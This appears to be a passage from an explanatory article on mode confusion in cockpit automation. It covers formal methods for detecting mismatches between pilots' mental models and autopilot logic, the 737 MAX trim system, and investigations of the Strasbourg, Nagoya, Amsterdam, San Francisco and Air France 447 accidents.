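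*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) shows how a pilot's mental model can fail to match the autopilot. The mental model has three states: holding altitude, capture active, and neither. The autopilot has four, because "capture active" covers both a capture that is armed and one that has begun. Selecting vertical speed keeps the level-off if the capture is only armed, but cancels it if the capture has begun. A pilot who thinks of the two as one state can't tell from that model whether selecting vertical speed will cancel the level-off.

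Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by analysing the same event by hand, looking for indirect mode changes. They suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made that change in his model, the program found another mismatch. Pressing altitude hold partway up now disarmed the capture, so a pilot who then resumed the climb would wrongly expect the aircraft to level off. After he fixed that, the program found a third mismatch, in which the aircraft would level off even if the pilot pressed the capture button to cancel a level-off already in progress. The search found no more errors after he made the button inactive during that phase.

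Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other autopilot functions, but they did not report the second problem in their manual analysis. Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his model matched the real autopilot, so the later mismatches may not exist in any aircraft. But they show that a sensible repair can create a new mismatch, and that a designer who has a model can check each repair in less than a second.

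Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's expectation at random, which produced many errors. He then added a light that shows whether the capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action. With this light and the repaired autopilot, the program found no case in which the pilot's action had a result she did not expect. But the model treats reading the light and acting on it as a single step that takes no time, and the MD-88 captain's trouble came between reading and acting.

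### What these methods need and what they miss

The analyst needs an accurate description of the machine and a believable one of what its operator thinks. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke defines mode confusion as a relation between the two. It exists if and only if the system, as the user perceives it, can behave in a way that the user's mental model rules out. He applied this definition to an autonomous wheelchair, interviewing a user to obtain the mental model and working backwards from the program code to determine the wheelchair's actual behavior. The two descriptions came to 1,200 lines, even for a wheelchair.

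Rushby, Crow and Palmer prefer to compare a design with a generic mental model, drawn from training material or from a simple expectation such as "this button should behave like a toggle". An interview captures only one person's beliefs, which are of little use for judging a design. Using a generic model is sensible for finding faults, since a design that conflicts with its own training manual needs attention whatever any particular pilot thinks. But finding no errors is reassuring only for operators who hold that model, and the wide differences among pilots in the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues suggest that many will hold others.

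The formal models also leave out most of human cognition. Rushby notes that they omit the difficulty of recalling the right mental model at the right moment and excessive demands on attention. They assume the pilot reads every light correctly, so they don't represent the Boeing 747-400 pilots in the eye-tracking study, who looked at the mode display without working out what it meant.

System size also limits formal verification. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews work that adds formal descriptions of the operator's tasks to the system model, and concludes that such verification does not scale as well as simulation. Simulation can include more realistic detail but tries only some of the possible sequences. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined verification and simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model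 Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* to look for automation surprises early in design. Leveson's group has moved towards a broader analysis. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, by Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), adapts a method of risk analysis that treats software, people and organisations as parts of one system.

### The trim system of the Boeing 737 MAX

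Two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led Barshi, Degani and colleagues to apply the state-machine approach to its pitch trim. An electric motor moves the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose up or down. On the previous generation of the 737, moving the control column against the trim stopped the motor, whichever system was driving it. The MAX added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trimmed the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall in manual flight with the flaps retracted. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled this cut-off while MCAS was trimming nose-down.

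In the notation used for the cruise control, s₁ is the autopilot trimming nose-down and s₂ is MCAS doing the same. Nothing in the cockpit showed which system was driving the motor, so d(s₁) = d(s₂). Pulling the column stopped the motor in s₁ but not in s₂, although the column cut-off still worked against nose-up trim from any source. Barshi and colleagues regard that asymmetry as a problem that would remain even if a display had identified MCAS. They also found that the original software could repeat its nose-down command without limit, and that nothing marked the point at which the stabilizer had moved too far for the pilots to counter by hand. Boeing's later design allows only one activation.

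*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, a companion paper by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, classifies the control column's unpredictable behavior as mode error. MCAS fits the definition of a mode because whether it was active determined what the pilot's input did. But the crew of the first aircraft had never heard of MCAS, so they could not have lost awareness of this mode.

The researchers did this work after the accidents, when they knew which part of the aircraft to examine. The manufacturer had both designs and could have compared them before the MAX flew, but it is less clear whether this mismatch would have stood out among all the others such a comparison turns up.

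Letting the pilot always override the automation would have removed the mismatch, but pilots make mistakes too. In *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023) examine whose command should take priority when the pilot and the controller conflict, and argue that always favoring either one can be catastrophic. On the MAX, the automation was acting on false data from a failed sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

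The same sensor had confused the first crew before MCAS activated. It set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column from takeoff onwards, and the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Barshi and colleagues think the resulting stress probably narrowed the pilots' attention and made it harder for them to reason through the problem. Their state machine of the trim system includes the pilot's pull on the column as an event, but not the false warning or its effect on the pilot.

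## Which airline accidents involved mode confusion?

Investigators have linked a few airline crashes to mode confusion. The best documented happened during landing approaches at Strasbourg in 1992, Nagoya in 1994, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are often grouped with them but are poor examples of mode confusion. In every case investigators could reconstruct how the aircraft moved, but they had to infer what the pilots believed, with widely varying confidence.

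### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain in cloud and darkness 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The main source on the crash is the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew changed their planned approach late. The controller then guided them by radar, but the aircraft was still well to one side of the approach track when it was time to descend. The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

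The A320's autopilot could fly a descent at a set angle (flight path angle mode) or a set rate (vertical speed mode). Both modes used the same display window, and their settings looked alike, with 3,300 feet per minute shown as 33 and 3.3 degrees as 3.3. They also used the same knob, and one click changed the setting by 0.1 degree in flight path angle mode and by 100 feet per minute in vertical speed mode.

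At 145 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet every minute. On a 3.3-degree slope it should therefore lose height at

14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute.

The aircraft began its descent at the right place but settled at 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times the intended rate. It hit the mountain just under a minute later, apparently still on autopilot.

Several indications could have alerted the pilots. The window showed the mode in small letters beside the number, but the digits were three times as large. The flight mode annunciator also showed the mode, with a box around any new one for ten seconds. A pilot looking elsewhere might notice the box appear, but could read the letters only by looking almost straight at them. The attitude display did not show the selected rate, although Airbus taught pilots to check their selections there. The vertical speed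 indicator was amber and at the end of its scale for about the last 40 seconds.

The pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, and they talked almost entirely about that and the flaps and landing gear. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the speed was too high and extended the airbrakes, evidently without asking why the aircraft was accelerating. Twelve seconds later he said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend," but the co-pilot was already talking about the approach track again.

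The Commission of Investigation could not establish with any certainty why the descent was so steep. The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, but there was no recording of what the panel had displayed. The commission called two explanations "quite probable":

- The captain believed that he had selected flight path angle mode and dialled 3.3 degrees. He had either forgotten to change mode or pressed the wrong button, since an identical one nearby switched the altitude reading to metres.
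- The captain knew that he was in vertical speed mode but dialled the digits he remembered from his briefing, without thinking about what they meant.

Only the first of these is mode confusion. In the second, the captain knew which mode was active but entered a number meant for the other, which is a mode error. Retellings of the accident can blur this distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, describes the wrong-mode explanation as "not conclusively established".

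The third possibility was that an equipment fault changed the number after the captain had set it correctly. The commission thought this very improbable, and its figures support that. Reported incidents suggested that errors over the descent mode went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. In 1.4 million hours of A320 flying, investigators knew of only one unit with a fault that corrupted the selected value. The fault would also have had to change 800 to 3,300, the same number that a mistake over 3.3 degrees would produce.

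Neither pilot had much experience on the A320. The captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, and both had previously flown airliners designed in the 1960s. Weeks before the accident, the captain had reported another automation surprise, in which he overrode the autopilot to stop a descent of 5,000 feet per minute. The company and the manufacturer never fully explained that event. The commission noted that accidents in the International Civil Aviation Organization's database peak among pilots with about 250 hours on their aircraft type. Part of that peak may reflect how many pilots are flying with that much experience.

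The commission could not show that the panel's layout had caused the error on this flight. But it judged that a crew new to the aircraft was quite likely to confuse the two modes, and that the error was almost impossible to detect from the number alone.

### Nagoya, 1994

The crew at Nagoya seem to have known which mode they were in but not how to get out of it. On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying the approach by hand. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) describes how he accidentally activated the go-around lever. This put the flight director in go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing, and increased thrust, so the aircraft rose above its glide path.

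According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the co-pilot pushed the control column forward to return to the intended path, and the crew then engaged the autopilot while the aircraft was still in go-around mode. The autopilot was commanding a climb while the co-pilot was trying to descend, and it countered his push by moving the horizontal stabilizer towards its nose-up limit. The column moves only the elevators, which are smaller surfaces at the stabilizer's trailing edge. For a while the two forces roughly balanced, and the aircraft stayed near that path while it grew badly out of trim.

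When the crew finally gave up the landing, thrust rose and upset the aircraft's balance. The nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft stalled and fell beside the runway. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994), the US accident investigation agency.

The annunciator displayed the go-around mode, and on the voice recording the captain told the co-pilot more than once that he was in it. The crew knew which mode was active but not what it would do. They apparently expected that pushing the column hard enough would override the autopilot. On this aircraft, pushing the column in go-around mode did not disconnect the autopilot, and nothing directly warned the crew that the stabilizer was opposing their input.

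FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese investigators blamed the design of the flight-control computers, the pilots' errors and the airline's training. It would be hard to single out one of these causes. A better-trained crew would have disconnected the autopilot, but the design also meant that pushing the nose down, a natural reaction, increased the danger.

### Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when a faulty sensor caused a mode change without any pilot input. At about 1,950 feet, the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus eight feet.

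The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. Because the aircraft appeared to be on the ground with its flaps extended, the autothrottle entered the mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown. The crew were using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter. That altimeter was working, so the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glideslope, raising the nose further as the speed dropped.

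The annunciator displayed "RETARD", which also appears when the autothrottle closes the throttles for an ordinary descent, so the word alone did not indicate a landing mode at nearly 2,000 feet. The problem was also hard to notice because the crew wanted the throttles closed at first. The controller had turned the aircraft towards the runway close in, and it had to join the glideslope from above. By the time the autothrottle should have opened the throttles again, the pilots were busy with a late landing checklist.

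The speed fell from the selected 144 knots to about 107, and at around 460 feet the control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. The co-pilot pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took control, but the autothrottle was still on and closed the throttles again, and several seconds passed before the crew applied full thrust. The aircraft stalled and hit a field short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

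The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2010 that the altimeter had triggered the mode change, that joining the glideslope from above had masked it, and that the crew had not noticed the falling speed until the stall warning. It added that they should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because the approach was not yet stable. The pilots knew that the altimeter was faulty, since the captain remarked on it, but they very probably did not know that the autothrottle depended on it. Sidney Dekker, who studied the crew's actions for the Board, argued that the manuals would have led pilots to think the left altimeter did not matter when the right autopilot was engaged.

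This accident was mode confusion in the full sense, because the crew thought the autothrottle was still holding their speed when it had stopped. The evidence for what they believed is indirect: the voice recording, and the fact that three pilots let the speed decay, which none of them would have done knowingly. The flight recorder also showed that the same fault had occurred twice during the aircraft's previous eight landings, and both times the crews landed safely.

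### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco in good weather. The pilot flying was a captain with many years on other airliners but only 43 hours on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. Both pilots survived the accident, so investigators could ask them what they had believed during the approach.

At about 1,600 feet the pilot selected a mode for changing altitude. The crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation added thrust and began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. Overriding the throttles in that mode switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the throttles where the pilot has put them and no longer controls speed.

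The annunciator displayed "HOLD". The captain told investigators he had expected the autothrottle to come back and keep the aircraft at its target of 137 knots. The 777's autothrottle does this in most circumstances, even when a pilot has switched it to standby, but not in HOLD. None of the pilots in the cockpit acted on the falling speed in time. It reached about 103 knots, and the tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

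The NTSB found that the Asiana plane crashed because the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, and the crew monitored airspeed poorly and decided too late to go around. It said the contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

Of the four accidents, this one gives the firmest evidence of mode confusion. No equipment failed. A recorder preserved the mode, and the pilot described a belief that contradicted it and explains what he did. He gave his statement after the accident, when he had a reason to defend his actions, but it agrees with the recorded inputs, since a pilot who knew that nothing was controlling the speed would have moved the throttles himself.

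The NTSB did not conclude that the automation alone caused the crash. Checking airspeed is a basic duty on any approach, and the crew could have saved the aircraft by doing so, even without understanding HOLD. Basic checks could also have prevented the accidents at Amsterdam and even at Strasbourg, where the crew skipped the height checks that the procedure required. Mode confusion put each aircraft in danger, and each crashed because nobody was checking the flight path by other means.

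### Why the 737 MAX is different

In each of these four cases, the mode had a name, the cockpit displayed that name, and the pilots had at least some training on it. The crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board, had no training on MCAS, the software that trimmed the nose down on a failed sensor's data. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the annunciator did not display it.

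Telling the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 to pay closer attention to their modes would not have helped, because they hadn't heard of MCAS, the software that was repeatedly trimming the nose down. The previous evening's flight supports this. Another crew, who hadn't heard of MCAS either, flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They treated the problem as a runaway trim motor, for which they had a procedure, and stopped the repeated trimming with two switches that cut power to the motor.

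Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 with 157 people on board, after Boeing had told airlines about the symptoms of the fault. Its crew also used the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They seem to have understood roughly what was wrong but lacked a way to correct it, which is a different problem from misreading a mode.

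Amsterdam is the most similar of the other four accidents, because it also began with one bad sensor feeding a system that controlled the aircraft. But the Amsterdam crew could have noticed the change by reading the mode line and then the airspeed, and recovery required switching off the autothrottle and adding thrust.

### How common are such accidents?

The answer depends heavily on how strictly one defines mode confusion. Of these six crashes, Amsterdam and San Francisco qualify under a strict definition. Nagoya qualifies if the term also covers a crew that knows which mode is active but does not understand it, and Strasbourg qualifies if the first of the French explanations is correct. All six qualify if the term covers any accident in which the automation did something the crew did not expect. Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, also appears on many lists, but whether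 it belongs there is disputed.

The official reviews have not settled the matter, partly because they had other aims. After the Nagoya accident, the FAA formed a human factors team, which reported in 1996 that crews were vulnerable in managing automation and in keeping track of the aircraft's situation, and gave example accidents and incidents. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has tabulated these examples alongside a 1996 list by Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, of mishaps in which automation was a factor. Such lists show that the problem has occurred in many places and on several types of aircraft, but they cannot show how often, because their compilers chose cases that displayed it.

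The FAA's second major review, by its Flight Deck Automation Working Group, came out in 2013 and drew on broader evidence than the first. The group examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observers' records from more than 9,000 airline flights. It found that pilots were still making errors with autopilot modes seventeen years after the first review, and that there were weaknesses in their manual flying and their programming of the flight management system. The observers' records are the most useful of the three sources for estimating how common mode errors are, because only they include flights on which nothing went wrong. But observers can miss these errors, since a pilot who holds a wrong belief about a mode may do nothing visible.

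Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, starting from the automation's behaviour instead of the pilots' errors. They traced how mismatches between the machines, the crew and the actual situation developed and were resolved. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises their six findings, two of which relate to mode confusion. Crews can have trouble keeping up with the automation's configuration, including hidden or poorly signalled changes, and complex automation makes misbehaviour harder to diagnose. The other findings concern automation interfering with the crew or with other automation, protective systems that fail or give false alerts, faults that spread from one system to another, and the shortage of time.

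The Rayo findings fit the accidents above rather well. At Nagoya the automation counteracted the crew, and at Amsterdam a height sensor fault affected the throttles. On this account, mode confusion is one of several ways in which crew and automation fail to work together, and a search for mode errors alone would miss many of the problems. Like the FAA's examples, though, these eighteen cases cannot show how often each kind of problem occurs.

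### What a count of accidents leaves out

A list of accidents, even a complete one, also cannot show whether automation makes flying more dangerous on balance. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an older type of airliner crashes ten times in every ten million flights, never through mode confusion, and a newer type crashes twice, once through mode confusion. Half of the newer type's accidents involve mode confusion, but it crashes one-fifth as often. Judging the automation requires estimating how many accidents it prevented, which accident reports don't record, as well as how many it helped to cause.

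Crews also regularly recover from automation that malfunctions, as the two earlier Turkish Airlines crews did with the faulty altimeter, but few of these recoveries enter the accident record. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), an FAA-sponsored report, discusses such recoveries in considering whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots. Counting only crashes therefore underestimates both what automation adds to safety and what pilots add when it fails.

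Airline safety has improved enormously as automation has spread. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (Learmount, 2026), by the longtime compiler of FlightGlobal's annual safety review, reports 41 fatal accidents with 2,230 deaths in 1985 and 11 with 420 deaths in 2025, although airlines now carry far more passengers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because 1985 was the worst year on record for deaths and a single crash can change a year's total by hundreds. Still, the long decline is real, and it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that glass cockpits made airliners more dangerous overall.

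The improvement may not be due to automated modes, because over the same decades airlines also gained more reliable engines, better weather information, collision-avoidance equipment, and better training in simulators and teamwork. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) breaks accident rates down by aircraft generation and discusses how technology addressed the main causes, but it also includes the growth of a safety culture in its explanation. Newer generations differ from older ones in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the autopilot's modes. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells the newest generation.

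"Automation" is too broad a category for this question. The A320 at Strasbourg had one of the most advanced autopilots in service, with a display that made a dangerous confusion likely. But it lacked a ground proximity warning system, a much simpler automatic device that sounds an alarm when an aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. French rules did not require one, and the Commission of Investigation listed its absence among the reasons the crew never noticed their descent.

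## Was Air France 447 a case of mode confusion?

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In its last minutes, the flight controls, the flight director and the stall warning all switched to states that worked differently from what the pilots were used to. It is harder to establish whether the pilots misread those states, and how much it mattered if they did. Their largest mistake was about the aircraft itself. Nobody in the cockpit recognized that it had stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

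The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators. Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down, but both flight recorders were still readable. They preserved the aircraft's movements, many of its settings and the crew's voices, but what the pilots believed can only be inferred.

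### The last four and a half minutes

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type. The co-pilot in the left-hand seat was 37 and had 4,479 hours on the type, but the captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his deputy.

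An A330 works out its airspeed from three pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air and measure its pressure. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and within seconds the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and autothrust need consistent speed readings, so they disconnected.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, the autothrust follows, and the flight controls change from normal to alternate law. The right-hand pilot takes over and pulls the nose up. |
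| 2:10:16 | The left-hand pilot says that they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The right-hand pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
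| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. |

The speed reading was wrong for 29 seconds on the left-hand display, 54 seconds on the standby instrument and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand display. When the BEA simulated the first part of the event without any pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to one side, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. On the real flight, the pilot's inputs made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which slowed it.

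The BEA could fairly easily explain why he first pulled back on the stick. The autopilot disconnection startled him, the air was turbulent, and he had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. The blocked probes had also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to regain his cruising level. The BEA was much less sure why he kept pulling. It suggested that he was absorbed in levelling the wings, or that he was carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted to make before the disconnection.

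### Did the pilots understand alternate law?

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The pilot moves a small sidestick, and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces, using a set of rules called a control law. In normal law, the computers keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law, that protection is gone and the pilot has to rely on a stall warning.

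On Flight 447, the computers changed mode because of their checks on the speed readings. They normally use the middle of the three readings, and if that value drops by more than 30 knots in one second, they switch to a form of alternate law. This is a clear example of an indirect mode change. After it, the same pull on the stick could have a different result.

The change also affected roll. In normal law, moving the stick sideways commands a rate of roll. In the version of alternate law the aircraft had entered, it moved the ailerons and spoilers directly, while the response to fore-and-aft movements stayed much the same. The right-hand pilot moved the stick almost from one stop to the other while trying to level the wings. The BEA attributed the swings partly to the time he needed to adapt to this unfamiliar response, and thought the difference between the two axes might also have contributed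 to his pulling back on the stick. Discussions of the lost stall protection tend to overlook this effect, although the evidence for it is better because the recorder preserved the stick movements.

The crew had information that the control law had changed. A message on the central display showed that protections were lost, and the left-hand pilot read out the change about eleven seconds after the disconnection. Both co-pilots had flown in alternate law in the simulator during their A320 training.

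Pilots can know the name of a control law without applying what it implies, as the aborted-takeoff experiment showed. When the stall warning first sounded, the left-hand pilot asked, "What is that?" The BEA thought he might have considered the warning irrelevant because he assumed the aircraft was still in normal law, which he would have had no reason to doubt until he read the message. The right-hand pilot never mentioned the change of law. The BEA wrote that he may not have fully taken it in, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

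Some of his behaviour fits that belief. He set maximum thrust and held the nose high, which resembles the recommended response to a stall warning just after takeoff. At 37,500 feet the engines had too little thrust in reserve for this to work. But a pilot who remembered the low-altitude procedure and forgot how high he was would have done the same, whatever he believed about the control law.

Even if both men thought the computers would prevent a stall, that would explain why they disregarded the warning but not why the steep climb from cruising altitude began.

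Whatever the pilots believed, the A330 in alternate law also gave them no cue through the stick that they were losing speed. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while slowing down has to pull harder and harder. The A330 in alternate law trims itself automatically, so it can slow into a stall with nobody touching the stick. The certification authorities had accepted this because the protections in normal law made the cue unnecessary.

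### The flight director came back in a different mode

The flight director's bars appear only when at least two speed sources are valid. If the computers reject too many sources, the bars disappear, but the flight director stays switched on. The bars return automatically once two sources agree again for about a second, but the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them.

Before the autopilot disconnected, the flight director bars on Flight 447 were guiding the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. The bars then disappeared and returned several times, and from 2:10:26 they were in vertical speed mode.

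| Bars visible | Vertical mode |
|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Hold cruising altitude |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Capture cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

No pilot had asked for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. The figure matches the rate at which the aircraft had been climbing a few seconds earlier because of the pilot's own inputs.

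Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, the flight director bars reappeared, indicating a slightly higher nose, and stayed for 53 seconds. They were now in a mode for holding a fixed rate of climb. An aircraft that is losing speed can hold that rate only by raising its nose further, so following the bars would have deepened the stall. In their earlier mode, which held the cruising altitude, they would have indicated a descent because the aircraft was well above that altitude.

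The flight mode annunciator showed the new modes, but nobody read them aloud. The BEA thought it likely that the right-hand pilot tried to follow the bars without noticing the change, perhaps believing that they would take him back to the cruising level. That would be mode confusion in the strict sense. The confusion would also have made the stall warning harder to believe, since the bars and the warning indicated opposite actions. The bars' disappearance and return may even have made them more credible, because a pilot could reasonably assume that they returned only when they were right.

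This part of the account relies heavily on reconstruction, because the recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not what they commanded. Investigators calculated the commands afterwards from other data. The speed on the right-hand display was not recorded either, so for some of the earlier periods they could establish only one limit of the bars' position. They could be more certain about the long period from 2:10:47, when, by their calculation, the right-hand pilot held the nose close to the bars but on average slightly above them.

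That is consistent with a pilot trying to follow the bars on an aircraft that was hard to control, but also with one pulling for some other reason while the bars happened to match his inputs. No camera recorded where he was looking, and he never mentioned the bars.

The timing limits what the flight director can explain. The pilot flying began pulling back on the sidestick within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, before the flight director bars first disappeared. When the bars returned in vertical speed mode, they initially directed him to lower the nose, and he did, though not enough to stop the climb. After 2:11:40 the bars were almost always absent, yet he kept pulling, at one point for about 30 seconds. Any influence they had was greatest during the minute in which the aircraft entered the stall.

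### When the stall warning fell silent

The A330's stall warning depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The cockpit did not display this angle. In alternate law, a synthetic voice calls out "stall" when the highest valid reading passes a threshold. A marker on the speed display normally shows the same limit, but it had disappeared along with reliable speed readings, so the sound was the only specific warning of a stall.

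The stall warning stops if all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle properly, and the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Flight 447 fell so steeply, with its nose so high, that its measured speeds dropped below that limit while the aircraft was fully stalled.

The stall warning could therefore be silent in two different states. In the notation used for the cruise control, let s₁ be ordinary flight and s₂ a stall so deep that the measured speeds are below 60 knots. If d covers only the warning, d(s₁) = d(s₂). Let e be lowering the nose. In s₁, the warning stays silent after e. In s₂, e can raise the measured speed past 60 knots, which makes the angle-of-attack readings valid again and sets off the warning. Raising the nose can then silence it.

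So the stall warning could start when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and stop when he wrongly raised it. After 2:11:45 it sounded ten more times. At least twice, according to the BEA, the right-hand pilot appears to have reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. The intermittent warning also made the situation harder to diagnose for the captain, who had missed the beginning.

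In design terms, this is the clearest mode problem of the three, but it came too late to cause the stall. The stall warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the pilots had referred to it. When the warning first stopped, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The investigators judged that it was doubtless already too late to recover.

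An earlier interruption in the stall warning may have mattered more. The warning's threshold is higher when the aircraft flies slowly. Five seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded for 0.9 seconds, and then again for 0.4. With correct speed readings, it should have continued for about two seconds longer and then sounded a third time, but the blocked probes made the measured speed too low, which raised the threshold above the actual angle of attack. Hearing these two brief warnings when they were most startled may have led the pilots to doubt the continuous warning 38 seconds later.

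### How other crews coped

The BEA examined thirteen earlier flights on which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. These flights are a useful comparison because their crews faced much the same mode changes as the crew of Air France 447. On all thirteen, the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law, though on one flight the change was only temporary. On most flights the flight director bars disappeared and came back, and nine flights had stall warnings.

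All thirteen flights stayed within safe limits. Their altitude varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents that followed a stall warning. Yet none of the crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director and set a fixed pitch and thrust. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly.

On a fourteenth flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, the pilots did react much like Flight 447's. Both pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one with the stick all the way back. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, with moments of negative g, but the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

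Flight 447's crew even handled one mode, thrust lock, better than many of the other crews. When the autothrust disconnects in this way, the engines stay locked at their last setting until a pilot moves the levers. The right-hand pilot unlocked them within about fifteen seconds. On five of the earlier flights, the lock stayed on for more than a minute.

The investigators could study only thirteen flights, those for which crews and airlines had supplied enough data. Even so, these flights show that pilots could miss or ignore these mode changes without harm, as long as they kept the nose near its normal position and pushed it down when the stall warning persisted.

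### Competing explanations

The investigators did not centre their explanation on mode confusion. The crew lost their speed readings and said so, but did not connect the loss with the procedure for it. The right-hand pilot's inputs upset the flight path, the other pilot noticed this late and corrected him too vaguely, and neither recognised the approaching stall.

The BEA looked for the reasons in training and cockpit design. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying, or the unreliable-airspeed procedure, at high altitude. They had heard the stall warning in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, when they were expecting it. At cruising altitude, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold. Almost all the earlier crews who heard the warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

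The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the pilots got no message about it. They saw only a changing list of consequences, including a maximum speed to observe. A few seconds before the continuous stall warning, the right-hand pilot reduced thrust, and later he said he had the impression they were going fast and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, and several cues could have suggested this. Around the time of the warning, an arrow on the speed display probably indicated acceleration, because the readings were jumping back up as the probes cleared. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stall for an effect of excessive speed. If so, he seriously misunderstood the aircraft's speed, which is not mode confusion.

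The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations on subjects including flight recorders, pilot training, simulators, cockpit ergonomics and certification. In its analysis, the BEA questioned whether flight director bars should return without crew action, proposed backing up the stall warning with a visual signal, and raised the possibility of keeping the warning active when speed measurements fail. Airbus and Air France had already begun replacing the type of probe involved, and the first aircraft had received the new model on 30 May 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off.

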